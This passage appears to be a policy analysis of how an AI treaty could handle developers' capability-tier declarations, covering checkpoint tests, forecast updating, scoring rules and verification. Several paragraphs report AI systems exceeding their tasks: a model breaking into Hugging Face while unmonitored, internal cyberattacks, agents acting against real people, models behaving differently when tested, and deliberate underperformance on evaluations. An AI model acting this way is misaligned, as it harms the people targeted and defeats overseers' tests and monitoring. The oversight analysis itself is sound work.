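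Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same definition and METR's public report and concluded that the company had probably crossed it already. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

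A developer declaring a tier of this kind would have to forecast both what the model can do and how a panel will interpret the evidence. A treaty could make this easier by tying each judgment to a measured result, such as completing a named attack simulation in at least three of ten attempts. The developer would then have a number to forecast, though for a new danger that number might have been zero for every earlier model.

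## How can tests during training correct a declaration?

A developer can test a checkpoint partway through training, use the result to update its forecast of the final score, and amend its declaration if the expected tier has changed. In the index example, one test cuts the standard deviation of the forecast almost in half. But an unfinished model usually does worse on tests than the finished one will, so a developer that treats a checkpoint's score as the final score will still tend to declare too low a tier.

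OpenAI revised a model's classification in a similar way in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that it did. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is close to the definition of Tier 3. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI decided when to test and how to respond to the result, whereas a treaty would have to settle both in advance.

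### From a checkpoint to an amended declaration

A treaty could require each developer to take these steps:

1. List the trigger points for testing in the original declaration.
2. At each trigger point, save a checkpoint and test a copy of it. Training can continue on the original.
3. Estimate the finished model's score from the checkpoint's results, using records of how earlier models' checkpoints compared with their final scores.
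4. Combine that estimate with the previous forecast and work out the chance of each tier.
5. Send the results to the treaty body, and amend the declared tier if a different one is now the most likely.
6. Pause training if the chance of reaching a higher tier than declared passes an agreed level. Resume after meeting the duties of the higher tier.

If the checkpoint itself already belongs in a higher tier, the developer should pause at once, whatever it expects of the finished model.

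Under the chemical weapons rules, an amendment is due at least five days before the extra activity starts. For AI, the five days would have to run from the test result.

Pausing training stops the model from improving but doesn't by itself protect existing checkpoints. It does let the developer take the weights offline, which is impossible while thousands of chips are using them. The weights could therefore be safer during a pause than during training, even before the developer finishes upgrading its security.

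Compute is the easiest trigger for inspectors to check. A developer might test at 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent of its planned pretraining compute. However, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took so little compute that a rule requiring a test after every further 10 percent of compute could have missed it, so post-training needs its own, more closely spaced trigger points.

Testing at fixed intervals, such as every 30 days, also catches improvements that need no training compute, like better agent software. Those tests alone would be too infrequent for a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, which could start and finish many training runs of GPT-4's size between two tests.

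With a score trigger, the developer runs a short automated test every few days and carries out a full assessment if the result passes an agreed level. Of the three triggers, this one responds most directly to the danger, but it fails if the short test doesn't cover the ability that is improving. A treaty could use all three and require a full assessment at whichever comes first.

### Updating the forecast

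In the index example, Tier 2 runs from 60 to 70, and the developer's forecast before training was 62 with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose a checkpoint now implies a final score of 68, and past estimates of this kind have had a standard deviation of 3. If both errors follow bell curves and are independent, then

new forecast = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

new standard deviation = 1 / √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

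where m₁ and s₁ are the original forecast and its standard deviation, and m₂ and s₂ are the checkpoint's. The more precise estimate counts for more. Here the checkpoint gets 74 percent of the weight, which moves the forecast to 66.4 and reduces the standard deviation to 2.6.

| Estimate | Forecast | Standard deviation | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62 | 5 | 35% | 60% | 5% |
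| Combined, independent errors | 66.4 | 2.6 | 1% | 91% | 8% |
| Combined, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 67.5 | 3.0 | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| Checkpoint alone | 68 | 3 | Under 1% | 74% | 25% |

The developer can keep its declaration of Tier 2 and be much more confident in it. If the declaration is still wrong, the most likely reason is now that the model will be too strong for Tier 2, rather than too weak, which was the more likely error before training.

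The errors in the two estimates are probably not independent, because both estimates depend on the same guess about how much later training will add. If reinforcement learning works better than expected, both will be too low. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the chance of Tier 3 is 20 percent instead of 8. If the treaty required a pause at 15 percent, the developer would pause only if it took this correlation into account.

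Combining the estimates also gives a developer a reason to start with a low forecast. If it had forecast 55 instead of 62, the combined estimate after the same checkpoint would give only a 2 percent chance of Tier 3. The treaty body should therefore also look at the result from the checkpoint alone, which the developer's forecast does not affect.

Sometimes the two estimates will be too far apart to combine. The 6-point gap in the example is normal, since the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. But if the checkpoint implied a final score of 80, the gap would be 18 points, which should happen by chance only about once in 500 runs. The developer's forecasting method would more likely have failed, so the developer should discard the original forecast instead of averaging it in.

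### Why checkpoints mislead

Halfway through pretraining, a model may lack abilities that it will have at the end. As with small models, the forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from near-zero scores, and a single ability can appear abruptly between two tests.

The learning rate also makes a checkpoint look weaker. It controls the size of the adjustments made to the model during training, and developers usually start it high and lower it towards the end of pretraining. While the adjustments are large, they keep overshooting the model's best settings, which keeps the loss higher. When they shrink, the loss drops, often quickly. A checkpoint saved before that drop therefore does worse than a finished model trained with the same compute.

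A developer can correct for this with a trial finish, which means copying the checkpoint, briefly training the copy with a falling learning rate, and testing the result. The final stage of ByteDance's 70-billion-parameter model added an eighth to the tokens used in earlier training. A trial finish of the same proportion at the halfway point would use about 6 percent of the planned pretraining compute.

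A pretraining checkpoint also hasn't had any post-training, so it may follow instructions poorly and fail to use tools even if it has most of the knowledge needed for an attack. The developer can give a copy of the checkpoint a shortened version of the planned post-training, and do the same to a halfway checkpoint of its previous flagship. The difference between the older checkpoint's score and the flagship's known final score is a rough estimate of how much the new model still has to gain. The estimate will be too low if post-training methods have improved since the flagship was trained.

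Testers may also fail to bring out what a checkpoint can already do. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about the company's safety policy, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that there had been "significant under-elicitation" in its earlier tests. The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken them across. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model forecast to finish only 3.6 points below a boundary.

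A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its assessment, including that this may be more common than the company believes and that abilities may change suddenly with scale.

Most of these problems push the estimate down, so the errors won't cancel out over several checkpoints. A developer should measure how far its past checkpoint estimates fell short and add the average shortfall to its current one. If past estimates were 2 points too low on average, the estimate in the example rises from 68 to 70, and the chance of Tier 3 rises from 8 to about 20 percent, even if the errors are independent.

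### Forecasting from the first 6 percent of a run

Early checkpoints can contain useful information before their test scores start to rise. Patel and colleagues tested this on public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using their measures of how well a model follows an expert's solution.

For each of ten multiple-choice tests, the researchers fitted a curve linking one of the measures to accuracy, using only checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps. In a 100-day run, those checkpoints would come from the first six days. They then used the curve to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as many steps. To choose the measure, they fitted each candidate to the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the one that best predicted the second half. They compared their predictions with those of two standard methods, one based on the model's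 loss on ordinary web text and the other on compute.

| Prediction based on | Average error | Largest error | Tests missed by more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure from expert solutions | 2.4 points | 6.9 points | 1 of 10 |
| Loss | 5.9 points | 13.1 points | 5 of 10 |
| Compute | 5.5 points | 12.9 points | 5 of 10 |

The new measure was the most accurate of the three on only five tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exact. Its advantage was that it rarely made large errors, which matters more for a declaration than being slightly closer on an average test. On HellaSwag, all three methods fitted the early checkpoints well, but at the end of training the prediction from loss was off by more than 9 points and the new measure by 0.3.

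Patel and colleagues also checked whether the measures themselves rise predictably during training. They used the curve

f(t) = a − b × t^(−c)

where t is the number of training steps and a, b and c are constants. On six harder tests, including competition mathematics and programming, they fitted it to the first quarter of pretraining and extended it to the end. The average error was 3 percent of the measure's total range. During post-training they could extend the curve to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of 3.8 percent of the range.

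On the harder tests, the researchers predicted the measure but not the final score. Their evidence also comes from one fairly small model, and they did not test agents. For now, a treaty body could use such a measure to decide when to order a full test, but it shouldn't use it to assign a tier.

### What triggers a test today?

Anthropic's earlier policy included a compute trigger. Staff would routinely check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last full assessment. Effective compute includes the benefit of better methods. If a company uses three times the compute and each FLOP achieves three times as much, effective compute grows ninefold.

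The old trigger could produce a test late in a run. Suppose a planned run uses five times the compute of the last model the company fully assessed. With unchanged methods, effective compute reaches the fourfold trigger when the run is 80 percent complete. If the new methods are twice as efficient, it reaches the trigger at 40 percent. Inspectors could count the chips but would have to trust an estimate of the efficiency gain.

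Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the reports and says Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

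The reports also cover unreleased models, which is an improvement on testing just before release. But a 100-day training run could begin and end between two reports, and outside review takes even longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published that conclusion on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. A treaty procedure that took as long could not correct a declaration during a run of GPT-4's length.

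OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a trigger based on the stage of training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI is still developing the framework. Reinforcement learning is a sensible stage to choose because it can move a model far from its declared tier.

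The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more flexible. It lets each developer choose its own trigger points for lighter tests, using measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. This suits a regulator supervising very different companies. Under a treaty, rival governments would want common trigger points, because a developer free to choose could place them where it expected no unwelcome results.

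Governments have started to pay attention to the period before release. AISI's statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially with risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to mandate requirements.

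It could not impose them anyway, since Britain has no law giving it access to models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models even before release. The committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as one of ten gaps in the UK's approach. Treaty inspectors would need a legal right to test checkpoints, because a company could otherwise refuse just when a test mattered.

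Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before deployment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them access like an employee's to the company's systems, staff and documents, with continuous assessment and a detailed report at least every quarter. Inspectors placed inside a company in this way could test a checkpoint within days, and nobody would have to send the weights to another site.

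### How often should developers test?

A model can do harm before it is finished or released. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A treaty that based monitoring on the declared tier could fail in the same way. Requiring basic monitoring of every declared run, whatever tier the developer expects, would be safer.

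Anthropic has also disclosed that three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that by August the company's staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Much of the exposure to such a model's risks therefore comes before its release.

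More frequent tests shorten the time a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. If a model crosses into Tier 3 at a random moment, testing every 30 days detects it after 15 days on average, and testing every 5 days detects it after 2.5 days. Completing the test adds to that delay. OpenAI took two weeks to reach a firm conclusion after its August announcement about Astra, so a treaty body might gain more from faster tests than from more frequent ones.

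Tests during training take little compute. The model in the sample declaration has 200 billion parameters. Giving it 100 tasks, with 100 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a fifty-thousandth of its pretraining compute. Skilled people are much scarcer than compute. The same declaration allows two months for specialists to bring out the model's best performance, so a team can complete only one such effort during a 100-day run.

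It therefore makes sense to run automated tests every few days and save full assessments for a few important points. The first is midway through pretraining, when a trial finish still leaves time to improve security. The second is at the end of pretraining, so that the developer can prepare before reinforcement learning begins. At least one more should come during reinforcement learning, when the earlier forecasts are least reliable.

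Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly signaling a higher tier, and the errors are independent, ten tests will stop 40 percent of harmless runs at least once. A quick second test before a long pause would catch most of these errors. The developer could stop training during the second test, so that a dangerous model wouldn't keep improving for several more days if the alarm were real.

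Testing can itself be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents went beyond their set task and took sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. Developers should test a checkpoint under the security rules for the tier above the one they declared, since the test is meant to find out whether the model belongs in that higher tier. A treaty would also need more than one qualified testing body. Otherwise, a single incident could suspend checks on every run.

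Between capability tests, monitoring what a model is doing can limit the damage. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the compute needed, so on the same chips a 100-day stage of training would take about 120 days. OpenAI now requires the system for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

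A long pause burdens a developer more than any of these checks, mainly because competitors may keep going. Anthropic gives this as a reason for no longer promising to take certain precautions regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A treaty that applied the same pause rule to every member would remove much of that objection, although a developer would still worry about rivals in countries that had not joined.

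## What form of declaration copes best with forecasting error?

A developer should declare its planned compute and a probability for each tier, and promise not to let the model cross a stated ceiling without filing a new notice. Even if the forecast is wrong, the developer can keep that promise by stopping and filing again. Declaring a single tier is riskier because an honest forecasting mistake would make the declaration false.

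### Five declarations for one model

In the index example, Tier 2 runs from 60 to 70, and the model's forecast before training is 62. Suppose its developer plans to use the compute in the sample declaration, at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP. After the checkpoint, the forecast rises to 66.4.

| Design | Declared at the start | After the checkpoint | Error it allows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No change | Any error about the tier | A form and a check of the chips |
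| Likeliest tier | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | None | Tier 2 duties, with 60 days' notice |
| Probability for each tier | 35%, 60%, 5% | 1%, 91%, 8% | No single result proves it wrong | Depends on the duties tied to each probability |
| Highest tier with at least a 5% chance | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | A model weaker than declared | Tier 3 duties, with 180 days' notice |
| Ceiling | Below 70 | Below 70, or fresh notice | Any result below 70 | Tier 2 duties, frequent tests and perhaps a long pause |

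A developer that declares only compute can't be wrong about the tier, and it has some room for error on compute too. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the EU's guidelines accept compute estimates within a 30 percent margin. With that margin, a developer that declared 3 × 10^25 FLOP could use anything from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^25. But without a declared tier, the treaty body would have no good basis for choosing between 60 and 180 days' notice.

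Declaring only the most likely tier is simple, but in this example the developer would be wrong 40 percent of the time at the start and about 9 percent of the time after the checkpoint. The developer would also declare "Tier 2" whether the chance of Tier 3 was 5 percent or 20 percent.

Stating probabilities solves that problem, but the treaty then needs a rule that ties duties to them. For instance, it could require Tier 3 security once the chance of Tier 3 reaches 5 percent, and resident inspectors once it reaches 20 percent. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice already includes a similar forecasting requirement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the Code, developers that sign it must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. They must explain their assumptions and may give the estimate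 as a probability distribution. However, the estimate is about dates and doesn't have to cover each planned run.

Declaring the highest tier that a model has at least a 5 percent chance of reaching gives outsiders the most protection, but it can impose long waits unnecessarily. In the example, the chance of Tier 3 is 5.5 percent, so the developer must wait 180 days even though the model will probably fall in a lower tier. If the forecast were 61.7 instead of 62, the chance would be just under 5 percent and the wait would be 60 days. A difference of 0.3 points, many times smaller than the developer's typical error, would therefore change the wait by four months. If the standard deviation were 4 points instead of 5, the chance of Tier 3 would fall to about 2 percent, and the developer could declare Tier 2. Developers therefore have a reason to make their forecasts more accurate, but also to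 exaggerate how accurate they are.

With a ceiling, the developer promises to keep the model below 70 until it has filed for Tier 3 and met the duties. This is a promise about conduct, so it works more like the chemical weapons rules. But the developer has to stop before 70, because test results contain errors and the model keeps improving between tests. Suppose the model can gain one point between tests, and test errors have a standard deviation of one point. To keep the chance of an unnoticed crossing below 5 percent, the developer must stop at a measured score of about 67.4. More than a third of runs with a forecast of 66.4 would reach that score, though only 8 percent would finish in Tier 3.

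### Reasons to declare low, or high

Suppose waiting is the developer's only cost. If it files for Tier 2, it waits 60 days. If the model then reaches Tier 3, the developer must pause for another 180. With a chance q of that happening,

expected delay = 60 + 180q

Filing for Tier 3 at the start means a 180-day delay. Filing for a lower tier gives a shorter expected delay unless q, the chance of needing Tier 3, is above two-thirds. If q is 5 percent, the expected delay from filing low is 69 days.

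A treaty could change this by lengthening the pause, but the pause would have to last 600 days to make a developer file for Tier 3 when the model has a 20 percent chance of reaching it. That could ruin an honest but unlucky company, and it would give every company a strong reason to hide the test result that triggers the pause. It's better to tie duties to the stated probability from the start. The developer can still misstate the probability, so someone has to check it.

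Developers can also make a model deliberately underperform on the test, and AI Futures Project warns that they might do so if rules depended on a capability measure. The group thinks inspectors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the training. It also suggests including private benchmarks, which companies can't prepare for as easily.

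Some developers would have reason to declare a higher tier than they expect to reach. A company whose site already meets Tier 3 security might file for Tier 3 before every run so that it never has to amend a declaration. It could also file a notice for every quarter and cancel the ones it doesn't need, which would give it standing permission to train despite the 180-day wait. Inspectors would then waste time preparing for runs that never happen, and other governments couldn't tell which notices to worry about. They might speed up their own programs in response. A treaty could limit each company to a few open notices and tie each one to particular chips and dates.

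### Was the forecast wrong or false?

A forecast is false if the developer did not believe it when filing it, so evidence that it was false has to come from before the run.

The developer should therefore file the forecast with everything needed to reproduce it: the formula it fitted, its assumptions about later training, and the results from all its small models, including the disappointing ones. It should also file a backtest of the method on its previous flagship. If the treaty body can reproduce a forecast of 62 from the filed data and method, and the method has worked before, a final score of 72 looks like an honest mistake. Leaving out three small models that pointed to 70 would suggest that the developer deliberately understated the forecast.

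Inspectors would need a way to learn about the missing models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes secure devices attached to AI chips that could help verify which tests a developer ran, at what point in training, and with what results. They could also verify some claims about later training, such as the amount of reinforcement learning. But they would provide no information about work in data centers that lack them.

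Employees can also provide evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes a way for them to check their company's declarations. An employee reads the relevant parts on a supervised computer while representatives of the company and the inspectors stay in the room but can't see the screen. The inspectors learn no secrets, and the company can't easily intimidate the employee. Staff who made a forecast could use this method to confirm that the company filed the same forecast it used for its own planning. Baker and colleagues caution that a company might still keep a violation to a small, loyal group.

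Compute is easier to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a system in which a data center keeps a record of what its chips have done. Inspectors re-run part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, then add up the chip-hours to see whether enough remain unaccounted for to allow a large undeclared run. If the developer in the example used 6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25, it could not blame the higher score on a bad forecast, because it would have changed the plan without saying so.

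Secret sites are harder to deal with. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes borrowing challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty, which lets a government that suspects a violation request a surprise visit. Inspectors could make the same kind of visit to a data center suspected of exceeding a compute threshold.

The evidence will often be inconclusive. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and then more intrusive access to the company's records or code. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the company turn off its chips while they investigate. Governments could also impose a partial penalty for an ambiguous breach, so that a company couldn't commit a serious violation in several deniable steps. A developer that had filed its data and method in advance could settle most questions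 at the first stage.

### Scoring a developer's record

The standard way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the statistician Glenn Brier introduced in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose the developer states a 5 percent chance of Tier 3. If the model reaches Tier 3, the score is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. If it doesn't, the score is 0.05², or 0.0025.

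The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines as one that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting correct probabilities. If the true chance of Tier 3 is 20 percent, a developer that states 20 percent will average 0.16, while one that states 5 percent will do worse, averaging about 0.18.

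That difference is too small to detect in a short record. Four times in five, the model stays out of Tier 3 and the developer that understated the risk gets the better score. Distinguishing the honest developer's advantage clearly from chance would take more than 100 runs, and no company trains that many frontier models before its methods change.

A treaty body could still notice if a developer's models repeatedly reached a tier the developer had called unlikely. Suppose a developer states a 5 percent chance of reaching Tier 3 before each of four runs, and two of the models reach it. If the stated probabilities were right, the chance of two or more doing so would be about 1 in 70. The body could reasonably conclude that the probabilities were too low, whether or not the developer was lying. But even if the true chance were 20 percent for each run, two or more of the four models would reach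 Tier 3 only 18 percent of the time, so the body would usually not see this pattern.

A calibration test, which checks only whether events happen as often as forecast, is easier to game. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives the example of a place where each day has an 80 percent chance of repeating the previous day's weather. An honest forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60 and 40 percent can pass the same test while revealing less. Even someone who knows nothing about the weather can produce calibrated forecasts.

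A developer could do the same with tiers. Suppose half its runs have a 2 percent chance of reaching Tier 3 and the other half a 30 percent chance. If it declares 16 percent for every run, its declarations will be calibrated in the long run, and none will reach the 20 percent level at which it must admit inspectors. The Brier score penalizes this averaging, but again only slightly.

Scoring also assumes that the forecaster can't influence the result, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. A developer can, for example by stopping training at 69 to make a Tier 2 forecast come true. That would do no harm, but pushing a model past 70 to justify a Tier 3 forecast would. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper scoring rules can encourage such manipulation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions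 with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect their own outcomes, as a Tier 3 declaration would if it made the developer more cautious. For a yes-or-no question, they find scoring rules that make nearly accurate reports the best strategy, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, which is a reason to score "Will the model reach Tier 3?" separately instead of scoring all three tiers together.

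The shortage of runs is the bigger problem. One partial remedy is to score more predictions from each run. A developer could forecast the results of 30 separate tests and several checkpoints, along with the final index. The errors would tend to be correlated, so 30 predictions from one run would provide much less evidence than 30 runs, but they would reveal a consistent bias much sooner than tier predictions alone could.

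The treaty body could also have its own forecasters work from the filed data and compare their record with the developer's. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a result about testing two forecasters when only one knows the true probabilities. Either the test identifies the informed forecaster, or the other's forecasts are nearly as good. The theory assumes a long record and a perfectly informed expert, and a treaty body would have neither. But a second forecast is useful even before either forecaster has a record. If the body's staff forecast a score of 67 and the developer forecasts 62 from the same data, the staff can ask about the difference before training starts.

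A treaty could also ask developers to back their forecasts with money. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) studies contracts that informed forecasters will accept and uninformed ones will refuse. A developer that wanted Tier 2 duties might post a bond worth as much to it as 1,000 days of delay, and lose it if the model reached Tier 3. If the chance of reaching Tier 3 is 2 percent, the expected loss is worth 20 days, much less than the 120 days saved by filing for Tier 2. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 200 days, and the developer would do better to file for Tier 3. But the bond would create the same temptation to hide bad results as a 600-day pause, and rich companies could afford it more easily.

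### A tolerance clause for AI

The 1974 nuclear understanding excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. An AI treaty would need a similar allowance, because even good forecasts will sometimes be too low. If developers filed 40 declarations a year, each with a 5 percent chance that the model would exceed its declared tier, governments should expect two such models a year on average.

The clause might say that a model which crosses its declared ceiling is not a violation if:

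1. The developer filed its forecast, data and method before training.
2. The compute, training subjects and later training stayed within the declaration.
3. The developer ran the scheduled tests and reported the crossing within five days of the result.
4. It stopped training and using the model until it had met the duties of the higher tier.

A clause like this excuses the developer for a breach but doesn't exempt the model from the duties of the higher tier. Those duties have to apply immediately, however small or innocent the breach, because a model that crosses into Tier 3 continues to exist, whereas a slightly oversized bomb test is over in an instant. People can copy the model, steal it or train it further, and it may have been dangerous for weeks before a test revealed the problem.

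Applying a tier's duties even when a breach is forgiven makes it safer to define a slight breach, which the nuclear understanding left vague. If an AI treaty forgave crossings of up to 3 points but still imposed Tier 3 duties at 70, a developer would gain nothing by aiming for 73.

Skipping a whole tier should never count as a slight error. Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and the model scores 70. If the forecasting method were sound, a score that high would occur about once in 30,000 runs. Either the method has failed or the declaration was false, and the treaty body should investigate before the developer uses the same method again.

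If someone copies the weights while they have only Tier 2 protection, the treaty cannot undo the theft, even if the developer acted in good faith. This is the main argument for requiring Tier 3 security when the probability of Tier 3 is still fairly low, even if the other duties wait until it is higher. The treaty could also require a written plan for a model that turns out too strong, including who will take the weights offline and where they will keep them. AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need such plans, along with internal rules to ensure staff follow them.

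### Keeping the evidence secret

The data behind a forecast is commercially valuable because a rival could learn from it which training methods work and how much they help. Companies would be especially nervous about a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, under which the technical body shares information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for a state in an arms control treaty to commit to a complete list of its military sites at the outset and reveal it in stages. The simplest version of this idea uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, but changing a single character of the file produces a different code. An AI developer could hand over only the hash before training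 and reveal the file later, and inspectors could confirm that the developer hadn't changed it. The developer would need to add a long random number to the file before computing the hash, because otherwise an outsider could work out a short entry such as "Tier 2" by computing the hash of every possible answer.

The treaty body needs to see the compute, dates and tier probabilities to set duties, but the small-model results and the forecasting method could stay sealed until a model crossed its ceiling. The body could also open some files at random. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a similar system in which a state proves that randomly chosen missile silos are empty. If inspectors opened one file in five, a developer that filed ten false ones would have about an 11 percent chance that none of them was opened.

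If the file is sealed, the body's forecasters can't use its data to make their own estimate. One compromise is to let them read the file at the developer's site and take away only their forecast. A hash proves when the developer wrote the file, but the developer could still have left out half its results, so the other checks remain necessary.

The EU's Code addresses the problem through legal rules. The regulator must keep what companies submit confidential, and it treats their plans as subject to change. That may be enough between a company and its own regulator, but rival governments would probably want the cryptography as well.

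### Is the capability forecast worth having?

There is a good case for leaving capability forecasts out of the declaration. A treaty could instead combine compute notices, which inspectors can check, with a presumption that each new model will be at least as capable as the developer's last one, then rely on tests during training to catch anything stronger. A forecast would add a number that nobody can verify in advance, that developers have reasons to distort, and whose accuracy a treaty body could never properly assess from so few training runs.

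Several sources give reasons for caution about rules based on capability. Finke thinks capability limits may be possible but prefers limits that are easier to verify, partly because nobody has defined capability levels that would withstand determined evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the science of evaluations is still at an early stage. AI Futures Project argues that a government could bend expert judgments of risk to punish a company it disliked, whereas cheating on a compute rule is easier to recognize. Capability forecasts would have the same weakness as those judgments. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, favors compute for now because benchmarks quickly become too easy and lack common standards, but it also asks for a capability-based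 alternative.

The critics are mostly right about the leading companies. If a company's last model was in Tier 3, the presumption already puts the next one there, so a forecast makes little difference. Forecasts are more useful for companies just below a boundary, because tests during training may come too late for them to build the security they need. Forecasts can also spare developers of weaker models from unnecessary duties. The developer that forecasts 50 has almost no chance of reaching Tier 3, but under a compute-only rule it would have the same duties as any other developer with a run of that size.

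Compute notices also miss distillation, which uses far too little compute to reach any plausible filing threshold. A developer that plans to distill hacking skills from a stronger model into another knows that the result may be dangerous, and a treaty could require it to declare that risk.

Forecasting would add little work for developers, since they already make forecasts for their own planning. Most of the difficulty would come from disputes over whether a wrong forecast was a violation, so a treaty should punish developers for hiding data or exceeding the ceiling, but not for predicting the wrong tier. If negotiators could not agree on that, they would do better to settle for compute notices and mandatory tests.
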